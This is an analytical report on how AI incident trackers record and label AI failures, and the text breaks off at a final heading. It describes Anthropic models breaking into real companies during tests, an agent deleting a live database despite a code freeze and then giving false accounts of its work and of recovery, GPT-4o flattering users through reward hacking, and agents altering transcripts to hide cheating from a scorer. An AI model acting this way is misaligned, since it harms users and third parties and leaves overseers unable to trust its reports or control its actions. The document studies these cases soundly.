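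The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) describes the PyPI case accurately. It is dated to the day of disclosure because, according to a note, Anthropic had not said when the event occurred. *Incident 1633*, in the same database, covers the AISI runs and lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as harmed, although according to its description nobody had identified any real-world harm. The field is also meant to include parties who were nearly harmed, but the public page doesn't distinguish them from those who were harmed. Neither record shows a label from any of the taxonomies, so neither has a coded cause.

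The OECD monitor has at least two entries on Anthropic's breaches, and both are labelled as incidents:

| | Entry of 30 July 2026 | Entry of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI led to harm | Its "use" | A "malfunction" due to misconfigured test environments |
| Harm types | Human or fundamental rights; reputational | Economic/property; reputational |
| AI system task | Other | Event/anomaly detection |

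The OECD's July entry is *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), and its September entry is *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). "Event/anomaly detection" poorly describes a model that was breaking into companies. The change from "use" to "malfunction" doesn't reflect a new finding about the models, because a misconfigured environment is a mistake by the people who set up the test.

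Anthropic changed its explanation of the breaches. In July it considered them closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had been doing their assigned task in what they took to be a simulation. In a reassessment on 9 September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It now found two forms of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

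The new explanation came from experiments that nobody could have run from press reports alone. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the signs of a real target became clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of which systems were off limits might therefore have helped a lot with Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 probably needed different training.

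This strongly supports keeping the evidence from tests, and it shows the risk of coding a cause too early. A coder who relied on Anthropic's July post would reasonably have coded the set-up as the cause, and would have had to revise that label six weeks later.

Even after the reassessment, people can still disagree about whether the breaches count as "misalignment". Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, so the breaches belong with the disputed cases in which a system pursues a human's aim by forbidden means.

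Tests can also show how often a model misbehaves. Of the 19 actions in AISI's runs, 17 involved Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI can't say how common such behaviour would be elsewhere, and it is unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

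### What the law counts

When Wei and Heim surveyed the rules in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California followed that September with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

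- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

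The last kind requires no harm, but it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

California's exception therefore depends on the purpose of a test, while the AIID's depends mainly on where its effects occur. Suppose a model disabled its developer's monitoring during an ordinary test of coding skill, without harming anyone. The AIID would probably exclude the case, but the developer might have to report it in California if it showed a large enough increase in risk. The AIID recorded the AISI case, but that case would probably not meet California's definition, because the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer. Anthropic's breaches probably don't meet it either, since Anthropic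 found no attempt to evade oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer, because they studied how to alter their transcripts to hide cheating from a scorer.

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025 as part of its RAISE Act. It would have included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. After amendments in 2026, the act largely follows California's definition and appears to keep the exception for evaluations, but it gives developers 72 hours to report. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

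METR's catalogue of agent incidents makes a distinction similar to California's. It leaves out tests designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, but 18 of its 44 cases come from METR's own capability tests.

### A separate record for tests

A database could give tests their own type of record and link each one to any related incidents. For example, the AIID would keep the PyPI attack as an incident and link it to a test record for Anthropic's later experiments on Mythos 5. The blackmail tests would have a test record with no linked incident. People counting harm could leave test records out, and people studying causes could search them.

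Nuclear safety offers a precedent for keeping separate records. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs different reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. They add that systems meant for learning often need different rules from those meant to hold companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reporting. Developers might share more about failed tests if those tests did not add to their incident totals.

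The AIID's issue category already partly serves this purpose, but it puts an experiment with hundreds of runs in the same group as a theoretical attack or a general concern. A test record would need at least the purpose of the test, the options open to the model, the number of runs and whether anything outside the test was real. Readers could then see that the 84% came from a forced choice.

The harder problem is deciding which tests to include. METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Anthropic's second search for breaches covered about 481 million transcripts. No database could record every failed run on that scale, and a collection of the most striking ones would have the same bias as a collection of news stories. A workable rule would be to admit a test only if the researchers have published the set-up and the results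 of all runs, including those where the model behaved well.

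## How trackers recorded the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy update

An incident database can lack an entry for misbehaviour even when the cause is public and the misbehaviour reached people outside testing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of what had gone wrong in training about a week later. Neither the AIID nor the OECD monitor appears to have an entry for the update.

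### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of sycophantic replies. When one user told the chatbot he was going to stop taking his medication, it answered "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Another user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) describes the chatbot as uncritically praising virtually any idea and supporting delusions and destructive plans.

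By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night, to reduce the update's effect quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the Sunday before the rollback that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The version OpenAI restored, which its staff called GG, was one of those updates. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

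### OpenAI's two explanations

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025) found this post "relatively thin" and preferred OpenAI's longer follow-up of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the second post, OpenAI begins each update by fine-tuning the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, OpenAI scores the responses with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

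The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, including better use of memory and newer data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

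Suppose a model's reward is a weighted average of a primary signal and users' approval, with weight w on approval. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.72 overall and the flattering one 0.66, so training encourages frankness. If w rises to 0.3, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so a small change in the weight makes training encourage flattery, although neither signal has changed.

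These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals. The company also called its account an "early assessment". The New York Times adds another possible cause, based on interviews with four employees. OpenAI had used an automated tool to assess whether people liked their conversations, and the tool sometimes rated conversations favorably when the chatbot expressed emotional closeness. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions this tool.

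### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The A/B result was weak evidence that the update was safe, because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to the reward. A model trained to win users' approval would be expected to do well on such a test.

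OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The New York Times reports, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

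The two accounts would lead to different labels for human error. According to OpenAI, the company missed a problem that its testers had only vaguely sensed, but the newspaper reported that some employees had identified the problem and that the company released the model anyway.

### Missing from some records, buried in others

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists all 83 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database (AIID) added in April and May 2025, and none is for the GPT-4o sycophancy update. Editors sometimes add incidents months late, so the update could have been added after the roundup. But in early December 2026, the AIID's *GPT-4o* page listed other cases and apparently still not the update.

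The update does appear in records of other harms, because the AIID attaches the New York Times investigation to two incidents. One, incident 1192, concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April after long conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed, though earlier versions might have. A researcher who learned of the update from this record could easily assume the update came before the death.

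Incident 1253 in the AI Incident Database, *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, is dated October 2025, when OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis. An earlier record in the same database, *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users*, covers March to June 2025, which includes the days when the update was live. It combines cases involving GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and other chatbots, and does not separate conversations by model version.

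The MIT tracker relies on the AIID, so it can classify only these later cases. The OECD entry closest in time to the update is *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), from 20 May, which draws on Reddit posts and a Rolling Stone feature. The first entry on the model itself, the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), did not appear until February 2026.

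| Event | Record | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| The April update | None found in the AIID or the OECD monitor | None |
| Delusions in several users, March–June 2025 | AIID incident 1106 | MIT: "AI", "Unintentional", "Post-deployment", "5.1. Overreliance and unsafe use" |
| Large-scale mental health crises | AIID incident 1253 | The same four MIT labels |
| Lawsuits over GPT-4o and its retirement | OECD entry, February 2026 | "AI Incident"; harm types "Psychological" and "Physical (death)" |

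The AIID's rule that an incident must involve harm or a credible near miss would explain the gap, because press coverage in April mostly described alarming answers rather than people harmed by them. Nobody seems to have confirmed whether the man who wrote about his medication had stopped taking it. The update could still have been recorded as an "issue", a category that Lam (2022) proposed because documented risks of harm were accumulating in the AIID's review queue.

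But the editors do not apply the rule very strictly. In May 2025 they recorded the chatbot Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions as Incident 1072. That case also involved a change in a chatbot's behaviour across many conversations, without an obvious individual victim. A lack of submissions or of editors' time may therefore explain the gap just as well as the rule does. Atherton mentions limited resources as one reason some incidents enter the database late.

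The OECD's omission is harder to explain by its definitions, which count something as a hazard if it could plausibly injure someone. A chatbot that praises people for stopping their medication meets that test. The automatic filtering is a more likely explanation. Most of the articles were about a company withdrawing a product update, so the monitor's language models may have classified them as unrelated or as "complementary information".

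### Applying the cause codes

AIID incidents 1106 and 1253 have no CSET or GMF classifications. If coders applied these taxonomies to the update itself, they would still disagree, even with unusually good evidence about the cause.

None of the leading GMF failure labels fits well. "Generalization failure" would imply that the model behaved well in testing and differently after release, but it had probably flattered the A/B testers too. "Distributional bias" could loosely cover a skew in the thumbs-up data. A coder would do better to create a label for a badly weighted reward and attach a passage from OpenAI's second post as evidence. It would be safer to mark this label "potential", since OpenAI wrote only that the changes "may have played a part".

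The values in the MIT fields depend on which part of the episode the coder considers. The entity is "AI" if the cause is the model's flattering answers, and "human" if it is OpenAI's choice of reward or its decision to release the update. The intent is "unintentional" if the relevant goal is OpenAI's goal of building a useful assistant, but it could be "intentional" if the goal is to win users' approval, because flattery is an expected way of doing that. The timing is also disputable, since the training error occurred before deployment and the harmful answers came after it.

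The risk subdomain makes a bigger difference. The classifier assigned both later incidents to 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use, which directs attention to how people used the chatbot. But OpenAI had changed the model in April, without any sudden increase in how much users relied on ChatGPT. Subdomain 7.1, misalignment, would suit the update at least as well, because its definition mentions reward hacking.

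Three mechanisms on Hoffmann's list for CSET could reasonably apply to the update. It was an AI failure if sycophancy counts as biased or faulty output. It was also a failure of human oversight, since people who should have caught the problem let it through. It could be integration harm if an agreeable assistant works as intended for most people but endangers those with delusions. A coder could record the first two together.

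The OECD monitor has attributed similar behaviour to different causes. *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) refers to a "malfunction or design". *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) describes the failure to challenge harmful statements as "use and malfunction". *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Exacerbates Bipolar Disorder, Leading to Self-Harm* (2026) mentions only "use", although the lawsuit it covers alleges the same kind of validation.

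### Four ways to describe the failure

The best argument for calling the update a specification error is that training worked as intended on a badly designed reward. OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged sycophancy, but the reward ended up favouring it, so the mistake was in turning the rules into a reward. Willison similarly calls the problem a "personality bug" and compares OpenAI's second post to the reports engineers write after an outage. However, correcting the weights may not be enough to fix the problem. Experts Goldman (2025) consulted saw no easy remedy and thought developers would have to substantially change how they build and train models.

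"Reward hacking" describes what the model learned to do with the faulty reward. OpenAI meant a thumbs-up to indicate a helpful answer, but a model can earn one without being helpful, for example by praising a bad business plan. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes sycophantic models this way, as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to look preferable without improving their answers. The term fits less well where users knew they were being flattered and enjoyed it, because they weren't deceived into giving a good rating.

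The case for calling the cause a product decision rests on choices people at OpenAI made. They knew of the testers' doubts and released the update anyway, at a time when the rate of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The decision to restore GG is even stronger evidence, because the company made it the default again after Altman had publicly described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. These decisions explain why so many people used a sycophantic chatbot, but not what made it sycophantic.

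The case for misalignment is that the model seems to meet both conditions of the test in *Goal Misgeneralization*. OpenAI expected its new system prompt to remove much of the harmful effect quickly, which suggests that the model could still give balanced answers. Given the A/B results, the other task that it performed well may well have been winning approval. OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be different ways of pleasing different people.

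The model may have only picked up a gushing style. Researchers with access to the withdrawn version could check by testing it with a user who dislikes compliments and holds a false belief. If the model only had a habit of flattery, it would probably keep complimenting the user. If it was seeking approval, it should stop the compliments but still agree with the false belief.

Specification error and product decision are the best supported of the four labels, and both can apply because the first concerns training and the second deployment. Misalignment is also defensible, depending on whose intentions count. OpenAI deliberately included users' approval in the reward, so the model's pursuit of approval was partly intended. The Model Spec ruled out seeking approval at the expense of honesty, but the employees who tracked daily use may have cared less about that than the team that complained.

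### Harm spread over many conversations

An editor can date the release of a sycophantic model but usually can't say which harms it caused. If n people use the model in a week, and the share who come to serious harm rises from p₁ with the old version to p₂ with the new one, then:

extra cases = n × (p₂ − p₁)

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the update raised the share of users who came to harm each week from 3 to 4 per 100,000. Then 20,000 people would come to harm in a week, 5,000 of them because of the update, but nobody could tell which 5,000. An editor looking at any one of the 20,000 cases would conclude that the harm would probably have happened without the update.

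OpenAI can measure the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o by giving them to comparable groups of users. A small A/B test would miss rare injuries, but it could show, for example, how often each version endorsed giving up medication. OpenAI's test mainly measured what users liked, and The New York Times reports that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate dates from after the release of GPT-5 in August and doesn't show how many of these people would have had such symptoms without a chatbot.

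The AIID has one way to record recurring harm, the "variant", which Lam introduced because some machine-learning systems produce many similar incidents. A variant does not need a report from outside the database, so users could in principle submit their own conversations. But it must be attached to an existing incident, and the AIID has none for the April update. Users would also have trouble showing which version of GPT-4o had answered them.

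The OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) treats the whole pattern of sycophancy as one event. The entry summarises studies from MIT and Stanford on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, and describes the problem as "systemic". Its explanation treats the psychological harm as having already occurred. Under the AIID's rules, the same material would probably be classed as an issue, because it describes no specific event. The OECD's monitor has this entry for sycophancy in several companies' products, which identifies no particular release or training error. It apparently has no entry for the GPT-4o update, the one release for which a developer had explained the cause.

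Reward hacking is easier to record when a single system does something visibly odd. OpenAI's boat-racing agent harmed nobody but has an AIID incident number, and a short clip shows that something was wrong. Most users of the updated GPT-4o saw only their own conversations, and those who liked the answers had no reason to report them.

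## The Replit database deletion and verbs such as "lied" and "panicked"

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been building for about nine days. Lemkin had been posting about the project on X, so journalists and incident databases picked up the case quickly. Most of what they recorded, including verbs such as "lied" and "panicked", came from either Lemkin or the agent.

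The agent belonged to Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice often called "vibe coding". Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

### Nine days of posts

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts in order. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. Then he complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He wrote that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test, an automated check of one small part of a program. TechTarget dates this complaint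 to 17 July and The Register to 18 July, but both place it before the deletion.

On 18 July Lemkin found that his database was gone. He had told the agent to observe a "code and action freeze", meaning it should change nothing. The project file replit.md contained the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", which the agent quoted to him in the reply that Hackaday (2025) printed. The agent told him it could not restore the data, but on 19 July he reported that Replit's rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked. He tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

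In a video on LinkedIn, Lemkin mentioned further errors, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. He also said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". In The Register's article, "this" seems to refer to the fictional people, but in SaaStr's own account the eleven warnings were about the code freeze.

Some of the most widely repeated details have no source other than the agent:

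| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | His posts, and the agent's quotation from the project file |
| The agent deleted live data | His posts and the agent's statement; Replit's chief executive accepted the account |
| The data covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent's statement, which SaaStr later repeated |
| The agent ran the command "npm run db:push" | The agent's statement |
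| It had seen an empty database and assumed the command was safe | The agent's statement |
| It "panicked" | The agent's statement |
| Nobody could recover the data | The agent's statement, which was false |
| It produced fake data and reports and misreported a test | Lemkin's posts |
| It created 4,000 fictional people | Lemkin's video |

The agent's account was unreliable. It was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and its claim to have "destroyed months of work" doesn't fit well with an app that was nine days old, although some of the data may have been older. The agent also said the database had looked empty before it ran the command. If so, either its queries had failed or something had removed the data earlier. Lemkin first suspected that the deletion had happened between two of his sessions. As The Stack points out, he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence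 of events, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

Some journalists repeated the agent's errors as facts. Four days after Lemkin recovered his data, Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the deletion could not be reversed. Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature as covering database changes.

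Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He promised Lemkin a refund and, according to CPO Magazine, a postmortem, which the company does not seem to have published. Over the following days he announced several changes:

- Replit would automatically separate the database for development from the one for production, which holds the data of an app in use. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported this feature in beta that same month, and Replit's 2026 documentation describes a separate production database for each published app.
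- A planning mode would let users talk to the agent without giving it a chance to change anything.
- Users would get better backups and one-click restoration, and the agent would get access to Replit's documentation on both.

These are remedies for the deployment. Masad's published replies did not explain why the agent had made false statements.

### The records in the AIID, the OECD monitor and the MIT tracker

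The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* and the OECD entry describe the case quite differently:

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | A human editor | A language model |
| The deletion, in the title | "Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze" | "Deletes Live Production Database" |
| The instructions | The agent acted "despite receiving repeated instructions" | The agent "ignored explicit instructions" |
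| The fake data | The agent "reportedly produced" it | The agent fabricated it "to cover up the error" |
| Recovery | The agent "incorrectly claimed rollback was impossible" | "Permanent data loss" |
| Cause | None given | "Malfunction and misuse" |

The OECD's phrase "to cover up the error" presents a motive as a fact, but the order of events is evidence against it. Lemkin complained about fake data and fake reports before he discovered the deletion, so the agent could not have produced those to hide it. The 4,000 fictional people might have come later, but The Register lists them among the agent's "other errors" and does not connect them with the deletion. Many news articles, like the OECD, described the fabrication as a cover-up. SFist (2025), for instance, reports that Lemkin said the agent tried to cover up the incident by fabricating reports and user data. The OECD's language model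 probably took the motive from such articles.

The AIID's editor avoided that mistake but made a smaller one. The record's title attributes a "loss of production data" to the agent, and its description mentions delayed recovery without stating that the rollback worked. The record also lists the "Replit AI agent" among the developers and deployers. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, which is newer than the record, a product belongs in the field for implicated systems. The record does not list Anthropic as a developer, so a researcher searching by company for incidents involving its models would miss this one.

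The only taxonomy applied to incident 1152 is MIT's. Its classifier labeled the entity "AI", the intent "unintentional" and the risk subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. Subdomain 7.3 is reasonable for the deletion but less convincing for the false reports about bugs and tests. Those could belong in 7.1, the subdomain for misalignment, if the agent had learned to make unfinished work look finished. The MIT tracker gives each incident one subdomain, so the label for the deletion also covers the false reports.

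### A shared database

SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest issue. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit then used one database for previews, testing and production. Lemkin had not realised this. With that setup, no one, including the agent, could have tested a database change without touching live data.

An agent can destroy data with a routine command, so this explanation doesn't require a motive. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, attributes most data loss caused by agents to a handful of commands that change a database's structure. One kind, often called "push", changes a database to match the structure defined in the program's code. If the code no longer defines a table, the command may delete the table and its data. Programmers use such commands during development, when the data is disposable. The command that Replit's agent named, "npm run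 db:push", is probably of this kind, although a project can use that name for any command.

A separate test database would almost certainly have prevented the loss of live data. But it would not have stopped the agent from acting during a freeze, and it is unrelated to the previous day's false reports. Replit fixed the database first, but that is better evidence that the fix was easy than that the database was the main cause.

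### A freeze that was only text

Lemkin's freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation and in a project file, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from making changes. According to SaaStr, users could also discuss a plan with the agent only in the environment where it could edit the app. Lemkin's questions therefore went to a system that normally responded by changing code.

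The second violation, on 20 July, suggests that the agent had a persistent problem following this instruction. It might have lost track of the instruction during a long conversation, or not considered a database update a code change. Or training might have rewarded it so strongly for completing tasks that it went ahead even with the freeze instruction clearly in its context. The first two would be capability failures, while the last would be closer to misalignment.

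When Lemkin questioned the agent, it could quote the freeze instruction accurately. This shows that it could read the instruction afterwards, but not that the instruction influenced its choice of command, or that it recognised a conflict and went ahead anyway.

### Signs of concealment

Lemkin said the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, according to a Cyber Express article stored in the AI Incident Database. The evidence for this is mixed. Lemkin seems to have found the loss himself, without a warning from the agent. But when he asked, the agent immediately confirmed the deletion and described it in very harsh terms.

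The false statement about recovery is also an odd way to hide a deletion, because it made the damage look permanent. An agent trying to conceal the deletion would have done better to restore the data quietly or tell Lemkin that he could easily get it back. SaaStr offers a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. The agent may have guessed, and a claim that all versions of the database were gone would have matched a conversation already full of words like "catastrophic" and "destroyed".

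The earlier complaints are stronger evidence of concealment. If the agent replaced missing results with fake ones and reported that a failing test had passed, it made its work look better than it was, as a system might if training had rewarded the appearance of success. But programmers often fill unfinished apps with invented records to see how a page will look, and Lemkin's posts don't establish whether the agent presented its invented records as real.

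### Evidence that could settle the question

An investigator would first want the complete, timestamped session log. It would show what the agent had read before it ran the deletion command, what it wrote about its plan at the time, and whether it invented any data afterward. Replit probably had much of this.

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how such evidence resolved another case. The company first examined the database's system tables, which show whether tables were dropped or only emptied. It then found a coding agent's session log, which contained the exact command and the agent's notes from that moment, describing the operation as read-only. The logged time was also consistent with the first new user record in the emptied database, created 72 seconds later. The agent had picked up the production database password from a stray configuration file.

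Notes an agent writes before a deletion are much better evidence of a mistake than a confession it writes afterwards, because no one has yet accused it of anything. The notes still might not reflect what drove the agent. In Wisp's case, data from the database also independently supported the log.

For Replit, repeated runs could do the rest. Researchers would restore the project to its state on 18 July in a sealed environment and vary one condition at a time:

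- They could label the database clearly as live. If the agent then stopped running the command, it had probably not known what it was about to change.
- They could remove the freeze instruction. If the agent ran the command equally often with and without it, the instruction had little effect on its behaviour.
- They could give it the rollback documentation. If its false statements about recovery disappeared, ignorance would explain them better than concealment.
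- They could compare tasks where a test fails with tasks where everything works. If fake results appeared mainly after failures, that would support the idea that they served to hide them.

Replit could have run a rough version of the third test without an experiment, because it gave the agent access to the documentation after the incident. Comparing conversations from before and after that change would show whether the agent made fewer false statements about recovery.

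### What each verb implies

Of the five headlines attached to the AIID record, two use "goes rogue", two use "lies", and The Register's uses "told fibs". Lemkin and the agent had used such language before the journalists did. Lemkin wrote on X that Replit "goes rogue", a day or so after complaining of lying, and the agent used "panicked" in its own replies.

| Wording | What it implies the agent knew | What it implies the agent was aiming at |
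|---|---|---|
| "Lied" | That its statement was false | To make the user believe it |
| "Covered up" | That something had already gone wrong | To keep the user from finding out |
| "Went rogue" | That it was acting outside its orders | Something other than what the user wanted |
| "Panicked" | Enough to have acted better in a calmer state | Nothing in particular, or relief from an alarming situation |
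| "Ignored" | What the instruction was | Something that it put ahead of the instruction |
| "Hallucinated" | Nothing that would have shown the statement to be false | Nothing |
| "Incorrectly claimed" | Nothing definite | Nothing definite |

Some coverage used both "went rogue" and "panicked" for the same action, although the two almost contradict each other. "Went rogue" suggests misalignment, whereas "panicked" suggests a breakdown of competence. SFist went further and had the agent "hallucinate" a "cover up" in its headline, although covering up a fault requires knowing about it and hallucinating implies not knowing.

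Verbs that introduce the agent's statements matter too. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent "admitted" running unauthorised commands. People normally admit things they know to be true and would have preferred to hide. The word therefore makes whatever follows seem more credible, even if it is a guess by a system that had just been wrong about the rollback.

Words that sound neutral can also imply a cause. The OECD's summary of the PocketOS deletion uses the words "mistakenly" and "misinterpreting", which imply a capability failure. The AIID used similar wording in its title for a July 2025 case, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files "After Misinterpreting Command Sequence". Editors who would hesitate to write that an agent lied may not notice that "misinterpreted" is also a claim about what happened inside the agent.

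### Why "I panicked" is not evidence of panic

A language model works by continuing text, and people have written many apologies that include excuses, so a model is likely to answer an accusation with an apology and a human-sounding excuse. It can produce "I panicked" whether or not anything like panic influenced the earlier command.

Lemkin's questions made such a reply more likely. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code and action freeze. The agent's answer, as quoted in LatestLY, repeats his question almost word for word, adding little more than "yes" and the word "active". He then asked why it had happened, and one of the replies included "panicked instead of thinking". He also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out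 of 100, and it answered 95, though it would presumably have given a number whatever the facts were.

Goedecke, who writes about software, argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that this kind of questioning also affects what a model does next. A model's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones, so a model that has just called itself incompetent may then act incompetently. Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin repeatedly pressed the agent until it agreed that it had made things up. If Goedecke is right, this questioning partly caused the agent's later errors, perhaps including its false claim about recovery. Goedecke offers no experiment, but the idea is easy to test by asking one copy of the agent a neutral question about the missing data and another copy an accusing one.

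Some of a model's statements are still useful. The agent could probably still read the record of its own commands when it named "npm run db:push", and Replit could check that claim against its logs. No log entry corresponds to "panicked". Researchers who study a model's internal workings might one day find a state that resembles panic and influences its actions, but they would have to measure that state while the model was acting, not rely on what it wrote afterwards.

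A careful coder would therefore check the agent's statements about commands and files before relying on them, and would not use its statements about motives to choose a cause label.

### Whether the verbs change the labels

MIT's entity field is meant to follow the way a source presents the cause. Nearly all the coverage of the Replit deletion blamed the agent. In Fortune (2026), Grigorev, a user of coding agents, instead hoped that others would learn from "mistakes I made" and add safeguards to their own work. A classifier would have more reason to choose "human" for an account like his.

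There is little evidence on whether wording affects the other labels. Besides the effect of commentary on severity ratings, Mylius found that his tool and human evaluators differed more often in categories that depend on how reports are worded. Both findings concern severity, but the intent label depends even less on things that can be counted, so wording could easily affect it too.

Atherton and McGregor want incident titles to avoid rhetorical framing, and they ask editors to describe the authority that an agent exercised, such as deleting files or sending messages. But careful wording in the AIID's own record does not keep phrases such as "goes rogue" and "lies to cover its tracks" out of the classifier's input, because the classifier works from the original reports.

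The classifier still assigned "unintentional" and "lack of capability or robustness", so five accusing headlines were evidently not enough to get this incident coded as misalignment. That is mildly reassuring, but a single case can't show which labels the classifier would have assigned if the same facts had been reported in plainer language.

The OECD's two entries on deleted databases suggest that an entry's labels may vary with its wording. The Replit entry mentions a cover-up and lists the principles "accountability" and "transparency & explainability". The PocketOS entry describes a mistaken deletion and lists neither principle. The language model that wrote the entries may have added these principles to the Replit entry because of the alleged deception. But the two events differed in other ways, and the same model wrote both the text and the labels, so the wording did not necessarily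 cause the difference in labels.

A researcher could easily test whether these verbs affect the classification by replacing "lied" with "made a false statement" and "panicked" with "ran the command" in the reports on a few hundred incidents, changing nothing else. The researcher would then run the classifier several times on each version. If "intentional" or subdomain 7.1 came up more often for the original reports, and by more than the normal variation between runs, the difference would be due to the verbs.

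### What plain wording can leave out

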